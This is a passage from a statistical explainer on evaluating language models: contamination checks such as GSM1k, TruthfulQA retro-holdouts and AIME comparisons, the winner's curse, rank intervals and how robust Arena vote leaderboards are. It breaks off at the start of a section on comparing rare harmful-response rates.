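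ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-2, built three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: one public, one semi-private for the live leaderboard, and one private for the final ranking. It tested candidate tasks on 407 people and grouped the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. On its *ARC-AGI-2* page, the foundation says it expects AI scores to differ by less than one percentage point too, if there is no overfitting.

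That expectation can hold only for averages over many such sets. If a system solves half of all such tasks, its scores on two random sets of 120 typically differ by about 6.5 points, and they fall within one point of each other only about one time in eight. Matching the sets by human difficulty reduces this variation only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for people and machines. The organisers also preferred new tasks for the hidden sets and left previously published ones in the public set, so the assignment was not random, and a system may have seen some of the public tasks in training.

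The available scores are compatible with well-matched sets. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that a system combining several AI models scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. The 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so it is no evidence of overfitting. It is also only weak evidence against overfitting, because a comparison of this size would need public scores to be inflated by about 16 points to detect the inflation 80% of the time.

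Variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran identical configurations of a small ARC model several times on the 120 semi-private tasks, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. A more sensitive check would compare the public-to-hidden drop for systems tuned on the public tasks with the drop for systems that never used them, because any difference in difficulty between the sets would largely cancel out.

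## New tests for leaked questions: mathematics and TruthfulQA

The adaptivity gaps on MNIST and Kaggle arose because people adjusted their models in response to scores. Language models can gain from a public test more directly, by training on its questions. Developers gather training text from the web, which contains the questions and answers of most public tests, so these can leak into the training data by accident.

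Ordinary reuse of a test set tends to raise the scores of similar models by similar amounts, but a leak raises only the scores of models whose training data contained the items, so it can also change the order of the models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of one small model. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six mathematics and science tests, and the version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests averaged 53.3%. The third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated model still beat it on two of the six tests.

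### Writing GSM8K again

GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replication test set built to check for leaks. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new set without help from language models.

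Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve, with the mix of step counts matching GSM8K's. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 problems were left. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models, which left 1,205 problems in GSM1k.

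People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained on older data also scored about the same on both sets, but one, GPT-2 XL, solved less than 1% of either.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 63 models on both sets. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size and release. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly, while the best models of 2024 hardly changed. A selection shows the range, with each drop also expressed in standard errors:

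| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop in standard errors | Drop with a second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
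| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each model's drop with the average log-probability per character that it gave to GSM8K's test items. The rank correlation was 0.36. (The abstract calls this figure an r², but the p-value of 0.03 and the Kendall's tau of 0.29 fit a plain correlation better.)

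A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though the models gave the test items a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it gave the items a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewards passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also train on similar problems, or release whichever version scores best on GSM8K. The drop on GSM1k includes all of these effects, so it measures adaptivity in general, not only leaks.

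The best models may show only small drops because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models are good enough to solve new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of only its largest model's training data. A model that solves 93% of new problems can gain at most seven points from having seen the old ones, so a small drop is poor evidence of clean training data.

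### The noise in a gap between two item sets

GSM8K and GSM1k contain different problems, so an analyst cannot pair one model's results item by item and has to add the variances of the two scores:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

GSM8K's test split has 1,319 problems. For a model that scores about 75% on both sets, the standard error of the gap between its scores is 1.7 points, so a drop has to exceed 3.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 3.9 points for a model that scores 50% and 2.3 points for one that scores 90%.

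By this standard, 17 of the 63 drops exceed the noise, but chance alone would produce only one or two. The paper's results table seems to show 22, because its p-values are one-sided although the text calls the test two-tailed. After a Bonferroni correction for 63 tests, only the drops of Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B Instruct remain significant.

As with the image classifiers, the same random draw of questions affects all 17 drops. Comparing two models' drops removes this shared effect. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had almost the same GSM8K score, lost 0.9. The difference between their drops is 5.3 points, about three times its standard error of about 1.8 points by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons.

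The prompt also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with different worked examples and a different answer format, and report that the same families still stood out. But only five of the 17 significant drops were significant again, and the average drop for those 17 models fell from 5.3 points to 2.8. The problems were the same both times, so chance in which problems were sampled cannot explain the change. Some shrinkage was likely, because selecting the largest drops also selects models that happened to do badly on the new problems.

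Answer format explains some of the other changes, because the scoring software can reject a correct answer that does not follow the format of the examples. A DeepSeek mathematics model scored 19% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76% with the second. Its GSM1k score was 3 points higher than its GSM8K score with the first prompt and 6 points lower with the second.

### Whether the order changed

Across all 63 models, 45 of the 1,953 pairs changed order between GSM8K and GSM1k. Kendall's tau is 0.95, about the same as for the ImageNet models, and it is high partly because the scores again range widely, from under 1% to 93%. Among the 28 models that scored above 70% on GSM8K, 31 of 378 pairs changed order and tau is 0.83.

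Math-Shepherd dropped from 12th place to 20th, which accounts for eight of those 31 swaps. It led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7.0 on GSM1k. That 9.4-point shift is nearly six standard errors by Wang's rule, too large to be chance even for a pair picked from almost two thousand. With the second prompt, Opus led on both sets, but its lead was still 8 points larger on GSM1k.

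Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied how leaked questions affect the ranking of 47 public models. They compared results on the original questions from four tests with results on paraphrases and newly generated equivalents. For GSM8K, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.990 on the paraphrases and 0.988 on the new questions. With the four tests combined, no model moved more than three places on the paraphrases.

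To show that the method could detect a leak, they added Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test items. Two of these models fell 10 and 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the originals. A model trained only on GSM8K's training problems rose two places.

Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks mostly raise all models' scores together. The clearest exception was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Relative to the typical model, it did 16 points better on the original items than on the paraphrases, and 6 points better than on the new items. Their method cannot measure inflation that all models share, so evidence for it has to come from other work. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and vary widely in ability.

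A paraphrase can change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, models that had not trained on the test items scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng subtracted this effect, and if they hadn't, they would have found contamination in nearly every model.

### A retro-holdout for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wanted a hidden split of it, which its makers had never set aside. They use the name "retro-holdout" for a new set that passes four tests of similarity to the old one:

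1. Models trained before the original test came out score about the same on both sets.
2. Software that represents the meaning of each item as a list of numbers finds the items within each set about as similar to one another as in random mixtures of the two.
3. BERT, a small language model, cannot learn to tell which set an item comes from.
4. People who have studied ten labelled items from each set cannot pick out the one new item among three.

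A set passes if none of the tests shows a difference at the 5% level. Haimes and colleagues built a set that passed for the non-adversarial questions in TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category. They could not rebuild the adversarial questions, because the originals include only questions that a particular version of GPT-3, no longer available, got wrong. On the finished set, BERT was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and people were right 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

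Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 newer models on both sets and found scores inflated by as much as 16 points. The inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. On GSM1k, by contrast, the leading commercial models had shown little inflation. One possible reason is that a capable model can solve an unfamiliar math problem by reasoning, which it can't do for an unfamiliar fact.

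### Why similar sets can differ in difficulty

Haimes and colleagues argue that once the two sets have passed the four tests, any significant gap in scores must come from the old items being public. That follows only if the sets are equally difficult, which the tests cannot establish.

A test may find no difference only because it has too little power. The scores of davinci-002, one of the older models, differed by 3.3 points between the two sets, with a margin of error of 8.0 points. A real difference in difficulty could therefore account for much of the inflation in some newer models. A stricter test would set a tolerable difference in advance, such as 3 points either way, and accept the new set only if the whole confidence interval fell within that range. For a model that scores 50%, this would require more than 2,000 items in each set, even if the two scores were identical.

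The older models are also weak, so they may score similarly on two tests even when one is much harder for stronger models. Haimes and colleagues compare them to a primary-school pupil who takes two mathematics exams, one covering all school years and the other covering the first eight years plus university material. The pupil gets similar marks on both, although a stronger student would find the second much harder. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave the older models worked examples and let them choose several answers, but this helps only to the extent that it raises the models' ability.

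Similar wording does not guarantee similar difficulty either. The classifier that Recht and colleagues trained could barely distinguish the old CIFAR-10 images from the new ones, yet every model scored lower on the new images. Haimes and colleagues also revised their items repeatedly until the set passed all four tests, which makes those tests vulnerable to the same adaptive overfitting that the retro-holdout was meant to detect.

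A set can also fail these tests without being harder. Haimes and colleagues applied their methods to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time and found that BERT could distinguish them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance. But people had solved GSM1k problems at least as fast as GSM8K problems. Comparing models of similar ability, such as Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, is the best protection against unequal difficulty, because a harder set should lower both models' scores.

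### AIME from year to year

Some tests get new editions without AI researchers having to write them. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 new problems each year, and developers often report results for two successive years as if the two sets of problems were samples of one test.

In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran several models five times on the contests from 1983 to 2025. Scores varied widely from year to year, and the models tended to score low in the same years. Most did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 contests than on others. Leaks could explain the low scores for 2025, since older problems have been online longer, but not those for 1994.

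The report also lists the scores of 12 models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Eleven scored lower on the 2025 contest, and the average drop was 7 points. Even if an evaluator averaged away the answer noise, the gap between two sets of 30 problems would have a standard error of about 8.4 points for a model that solves 70%. Testing more models would hardly reduce this error, so the average drop could be due to chance in which problems were chosen.

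The models' order changed more than it did on GSM1k. Eight of the 66 pairs switched places, for a tau of 0.74, though developers reported some of the scores themselves and the usual variation between runs also contributed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B lost 17.8 points, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 3.3, even though Abdin and colleagues had chosen its final version by its AIME 2024 score.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 results and the human scores, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the AIME pattern to contamination.

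For a single model, 10 to 20 points is only one or two standard errors, since problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. A 40-point gap is far larger than noise would explain. Even a new contest can contain problems similar to ones already online, as eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems were.

Model rankings were fairly similar across contests, with Spearman correlations above 0.8 among AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. But MathArena's published error bars are too narrow for predicting a score on another contest, because they treat four answers to one problem as answers to four separate problems. The error bars should be about 1.6 times as wide under the U-shaped distribution.

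### Rewriting the problems

Rewriting existing problems keeps the new set closer to the old one. In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve annotators rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, they wrote a simple version that the original method still solves and a hard version with a small change that makes that method fail.

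In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the following speaker, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12 on the hard version.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, by 5 to 32 points, but those problems are harder than the originals, so the drops do not measure leaks. The simple versions are a better check, and most scores changed little on them. But MetaMath-13B solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training split and only 7% of their simple rewrites, a strong sign that it had memorised solutions.

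Six of the 153 pairs of models changed order on the simple versions and nine on the hard ones. In two of the nine, a small mathematics specialist fell behind a larger general model. NuminaMath-7B led Claude 3 Opus by 1.8 points on the originals but trailed it by 9.3 on the hard versions, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell behind GPT-4 Turbo in a similar way. Assuming the two sets are independent, these shifts are two to three standard errors, which is only suggestive because the pairs were chosen after seeing the results.

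### Monthly editions

By late 2026, these contests and word problems had become too easy to separate the best models. The leading models had passed 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, and GPT-5 reached 95% on AIME 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that MathArena has retired its competition tests and now draws its questions from new research papers. Its ArXivMath test normally gets a new edition every month, which counts towards the ranking for three months. On MathArena's current tests, GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 80.6%, while GPT-5 scores just under 20%.

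Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which they take as evidence that leaks have little effect. But single editions, such as the 57-question one from August 2026, are too small to rule out a moderate effect. If a model solves 80% of the questions and answers each one once, the gap between its scores on two editions of that size has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so inflation of less than about 15 points would usually go unnoticed in one comparison. Pooling results from many models and months could detect smaller effects if the editions stayed equally difficult, but MathArena deliberately made the August questions harder.

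## From scores to ranks on leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks many models by their scores on the same test. Readers usually look first at the top model. Because they pick it for its high score, that score probably overstates how good the model is, even if the test is fair to every model.

### The winner's luck

Suppose ten models are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so on average the winner will score about 3 points above its true level and the last-place model about 3 points below, a spread of six points. On a second, equivalent split, the winner would lose those 3 points on average and have a one in ten chance of winning again. Someone who retested only the winner could mistake the drop for a sign of leaked questions.

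With a hundred equally good models, the bias grows to about 5 points. It is smaller if the models answer the same items, because some of the luck then raises or lowers all the scores together. With the correlation of 0.5 that Wang's rule of thumb implies, the winner of ten would score about 2.2 points too high. Real differences between models also reduce the bias, but first place remains unreliable unless those differences are large. A model truly 2 points better than the other nine would finish first only about a third of the time if the errors were independent.

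Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for 14 benchmarks. They drew thousands of random samples of each benchmark's items, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on that sample than on the full test. The average excess, scaled to the size of the full test, is the amount to subtract from the leader's score.

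Each sample has to be smaller than the test itself, such as 268 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The full results already include the leader's luck, so full-size samples would make a lucky lead look real. Smaller samples are noisy enough to change the order of models with close scores.

The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest were on tests with 50 items each. On SWE-bench Verified, two systems shared first place in February 2026 with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. A rise that small can still be real if the new system solves nearly all the tasks the old one did and a few more, so comparing the two systems task by task is a better way to check a claimed record.

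Xu and colleagues also measured how far a leader falls on an equivalent split. They randomly divided each benchmark's items in half, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over many divisions, the leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on a typical benchmark, and by 0.73 after the correction. The bias on a full test is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The correction covers only item noise, and it can overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

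### Overlapping intervals

A confidence interval for a score describes one model, but a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. If ten models have independent 95% intervals, all ten intervals contain their true scores only about 60% of the time. Ranks inferred from those intervals can therefore be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

Overlapping intervals are also poor evidence of a tie. Suppose one model scores 70% and another 75% on the same 500 items. Their intervals overlap, running from 66% to 74% and from 71% to 79%. But the paired standard error of the gap is about 2 points by Wang's rule, so the five-point lead is significant. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, two intervals stop overlapping only when the gap is twice as large as it needs to be for significance in a paired test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compares human and AI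 forecasts for 30 ventures, avoids this problem by resampling the ventures and computing the difference between each pair of forecasters.

Models may not be equal even when a paired test finds no significant difference between them. If each gap has a standard error of 2 points, models that score 70%, 73% and 76% do not differ significantly from their neighbours, but the first and third differ by three standard errors. Calling the neighbours tied would mean calling all three tied. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for generating the next part of a story, avoids this. Its top two systems scored 7.749 and 7.730, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.011 to 0.050. The paper reports the comparison as unresolved and does not use such results to group systems into "tied" tiers.

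Making more comparisons also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten are equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level gives at least one false difference about 60% of the time. Holm's procedure gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and detects more real differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by 45, the next with 5% divided by 44, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

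### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models that are truly better. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use this to build a 95% rank interval for each model:

1. Run a paired test for every pair of models, in both directions.
2. For a given model, collect the tests of whether each other model is better. Apply Holm's procedure at the 2.5% level and count the models that are significantly better.
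3. Do the same for the models that are significantly worse.
4. The best possible rank is one plus the first count. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the second count.

For example, five models answer the same items, and every gap has a standard error of 2 points:

| Model | Score | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76% | none | S, T | 1–3 |
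| Q | 74% | none | T | 1–4 |
| R | 72% | none | T | 1–4 |
| S | 70% | P | T | 2–4 |
| T | 62% | P, Q, R, S | none | 5 |

The data establish that T is last and that S is not first, but the order of P, Q and R is open.

Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of being right for a model the reader chose in advance. That chance does not extend to all five intervals being right at once, or to the interval of whichever model came first. Covering those cases requires applying Holm's procedure to all 20 directional tests together.

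Rank intervals can also be built by resampling the items many times and recording the range of ranks each model takes. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the pairwise method. Some of the shortfall arises because they count a tied model's interval as correct only if it includes every rank the tie spans. If three models tie for first, each one's interval has to include ranks 1, 2 and 3.

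Every method of this kind also assumes that the intervals are computed once, after a preset number of items. In practice, people watch leaderboard results come in and may stop when the order looks clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the rank intervals 200 times along the way. Depending on the test, at least one check produced a false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, while a single planned check did so in less than 4%.

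To fix this, they imagine a gambler who bets on each new item that model A will outscore model B. If A is not better, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. Reaching that multiple is therefore good evidence that A is better, no matter how often anyone checks the results. When they extended the method to all the models at once, it produced a false statement in 1.6% of the simulated runs.

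### The set of possible winners

Someone who only wants to know which model is best does not need an interval for every rank. Multiple comparisons with the best is a method that returns a set of models that contains the true best one at least 95% of the time. With a paired bootstrap, it works like this:

1. For each candidate model, measure how far it trails every other model, in standard errors of the paired gap.
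2. Resample the items many times, using the same items for all models. In each resample, record the largest amount by which luck alone moved any of these gaps against the candidate.
3. Take the value that this largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the resamples.
4. Remove the candidate if it trails any other model by more than that value. Otherwise, keep it.

The true best model drops out only if another model outscores it by more than the threshold by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the five-model example, the threshold is about 2.2 standard errors, or 4.3 points, if the models' errors are equally correlated. R trails P by 4 points and stays in, while S trails by 6 and drops out, so the set is P, Q and R. The leader's first place is statistically secure only if no other model is in the set.

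*The Leaderboard Lottery* applies this method to simulated data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models. The model with the highest score was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models.

Because the data are simulated, the results depend on how closely the simulation reproduces the gaps between real models. The reported winner can still be a good choice when the success rate is low. If twenty models are within half a point of each other, the highest scorer will rarely be the best model, but a user who picks it loses little.

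The sets can be small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds them with a different method, which narrowed the set to a single model on data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

### Neighbours at the top

Kotawala audited the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Of the nine pairs of neighbours, four were unresolved, and six were once the calculation treated the 14 subjects as groups. "Unresolved" here means that the test has too few items to detect a gap of the measured size 80% of the time. The table shows five of the nine pairs:

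| Places | Gap | Items needed | Items needed with subjects as groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 points | 1,700 | 2,300 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 points | 34,000 | 41,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 points | 430 | 13,600 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 points | 5,800 | 39,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 points | 13,100 | 24,600 |

The gap between two models' scores is a poor guide to whether a test can reliably rank them. The top two models are only 1.18 points apart, but they get nearly the same items right, so 2,300 items are enough to rank them even with grouping. The fifth- and sixth-place models are further apart, but they are harder to rank because they are good at different subjects.

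An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. The gap between eighth and ninth place is about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 without grouping, but it counts as unresolved because Kotawala's standard requires 2.8. The audit therefore shows that the test is too small to resolve four of the nine gaps by that standard, not that those four orderings are wrong.

The count of six depends on how the items are grouped. It fell to five when Kotawala split each subject in half, and grouping the items by four levels of difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved. The grouped figures apply to new subjects, not to a second test with the same 14.

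On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues found that the two tied leaders each finished first in about 30% of their samples, and the third-place system did so in 26%. They put systems in the same tier if their rank intervals shared at least one position. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 systems with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals.

Khosravi and Huo found that models are much harder to order at the top of a leaderboard than across all of it. They scored 395 models on a random half of each of six benchmarks and counted how many of the orderings on the full benchmark their method could certify from that half. On MMLU, it certified 86% of the orderings among all the models but only 50% among the top twenty. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the figures were 48% and 0%. These results concern the order on the full benchmark, and predicting the order on a new set of items would be harder.

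*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that leaderboard results often do not establish which of two systems with neighbouring ranks is better, and that the rule for counting repeated attempts can change which system ranks first.

### Ranks that change from task to task

Many leaderboards average over several tasks, and a model's rank can differ between them. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They built rank intervals from the same scores in three ways:

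- When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models had clearly distinct ranks.
- When they treated each wording as one observation, the ranks were about as clear.
- When they treated each subject as one observation, many intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth.

The first analysis has 570,000 observations, but they are far from independent, so its precision applies only to this set of questions and prompts. The contrast between the other two analyses suggests that a new set of subjects would reorder these models more than a new set of prompt wordings. The result held with only 57 wordings, to match the number of subjects.

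The models formed several distinct groups on the clinical knowledge questions, but almost none of them differed significantly on the virology questions. Each subject had 100 questions, so the virology result may reflect item noise as much as real similarity between the models.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and counting one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that margin.

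*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* also predicts a model's rank on a new task. It computes the model's rank interval on each known task, sorts the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and takes a low value from the first list and a high value from the second. With 47 MMLU subjects, for example, it used the 12th-lowest lower end and the 36th-lowest upper end. This range is guaranteed to contain the model's rank on a new subject only 45% of the time, so it mainly describes the model's typical ranks. Of the 15 models, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct kept a steady rank across subjects. More questions per subject would make each subject's ranking more precise but would not make the rankings the same across subjects.

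### Leaderboards built from votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, has no answer key. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The standard way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Different pairs of models answer different prompts, so much of the advantage of pairing is lost. The noise also includes the voters' tastes and mistakes.

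Arena publishes a raw rank for each model and a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals of the scores. A model's best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose entire interval is above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

Neuhof and Benjamini computed both kinds of interval for 45 models from a public set of Arena votes. OpenAI's o3 ranked second, with an interval of 1,076 to 1,089. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was entirely above o3's, and five other models' intervals overlapped it, so o3's rank spread was 2 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but the order of the models in the next seven places was largely unresolved.

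The rank spread depends on whether confidence intervals overlap and doesn't correct for the number of models. These two flaws partly cancel, so it matched the rank intervals from pairwise tests for about half of the models and was usually only slightly narrower for the rest. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, requiring that their confidence intervals not overlap is like testing the difference at a significance level of about 0.6%, which is roughly a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons. The cancellation is a coincidence, and it would not hold for a test on which all models answer the same items.

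Developers can also exploit the winner's curse. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one company tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released one publicly in second place. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. If the first 2,000 votes stay in the data, the bias they introduced shrinks to about a tenth of its original size once the model has 20,000 votes. But the score is most inflated on the day of release, when it gets the most attention.

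### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes would have to be deleted to change the leader. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recomputed the scores. The recomputed scores confirm every reversal they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

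| Leaderboard | Votes deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Deleting two votes from Chatbot Arena made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, one of these two models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news report on the research, quotes co-author Tamara Broderick suggesting that some influential voters may have clicked the wrong button.

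This sensitivity is different from sampling error. A standard error describes how much the result would change if a new random set of users voted. Deleting votes chosen to change the result is a worst case, because every deletion pushes the result the same way. Losing two of the 57,477 votes at random would almost never matter.

The two measures also respond differently to the amount of data. Suppose two models meet in $n$ votes without ties, and the leader is ahead by $z$ standard errors. Its margin is then $z\sqrt{n}$ votes, so deleting that many of its wins produces a tie. As a share of all the votes, that is $z/\sqrt{n}$. For a lead that is just significant, the numbers are:

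| Votes | Wins to delete for a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

The statistical evidence for the leader is equally strong in all three cases, but the largest dataset looks the most fragile. Huang and colleagues treat a ranking as robust if it does not change when 1% of the votes are deleted. This standard is much harder for a large leaderboard to meet than for a small one.

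They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. The expert raters cannot be the whole explanation, since the version with an AI judge was also fairly robust. MT-bench also has far fewer votes than Chatbot Arena and compares only six models. Its leaders, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were less alike than two previews of the same model.

The Chatbot Arena result is informative despite these differences. Deleting two votes could reverse the order of the top two models only because their scores were almost identical, so a confidence interval for the gap would also have shown that first place was undecided. Unlike the interval, the deletion test identifies the votes responsible, so the leaderboard's operators can check them for errors or manipulation.

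## Comparing rates of harmful behaviour that is rare

Well-behaved models rarely respond harmfully, so most prompts in a safety test give no information about which of two models is safer. Suppose models G and H answer the same 400 harmful requests. G responds harmfully to 8 of them (2%) and H to 16 (4%), and they never both respond harmfully to the same request.

Both models behave safely on 376 prompts, so McNemar's test uses only the 24 on which they differ. In the accuracy example, models A and B disagreed on 106 of 500 items. Of the 24 prompts, G behaves harmfully on 8 and H on 16. If the two models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so even a twofold difference in harm rate could be due to chance. The data are compatible with H being anywhere from slightly safer than G to more than four times as harmful.

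Pairing gains nothing here because the models never fail on the same prompt. The result would be different if their failures overlapped:

| Both fail | Only G fails | Only H fails | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |

The harm rates are 2% and 4% in every row. Those rates and the number of prompts aren't enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

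### Power at low harm rates

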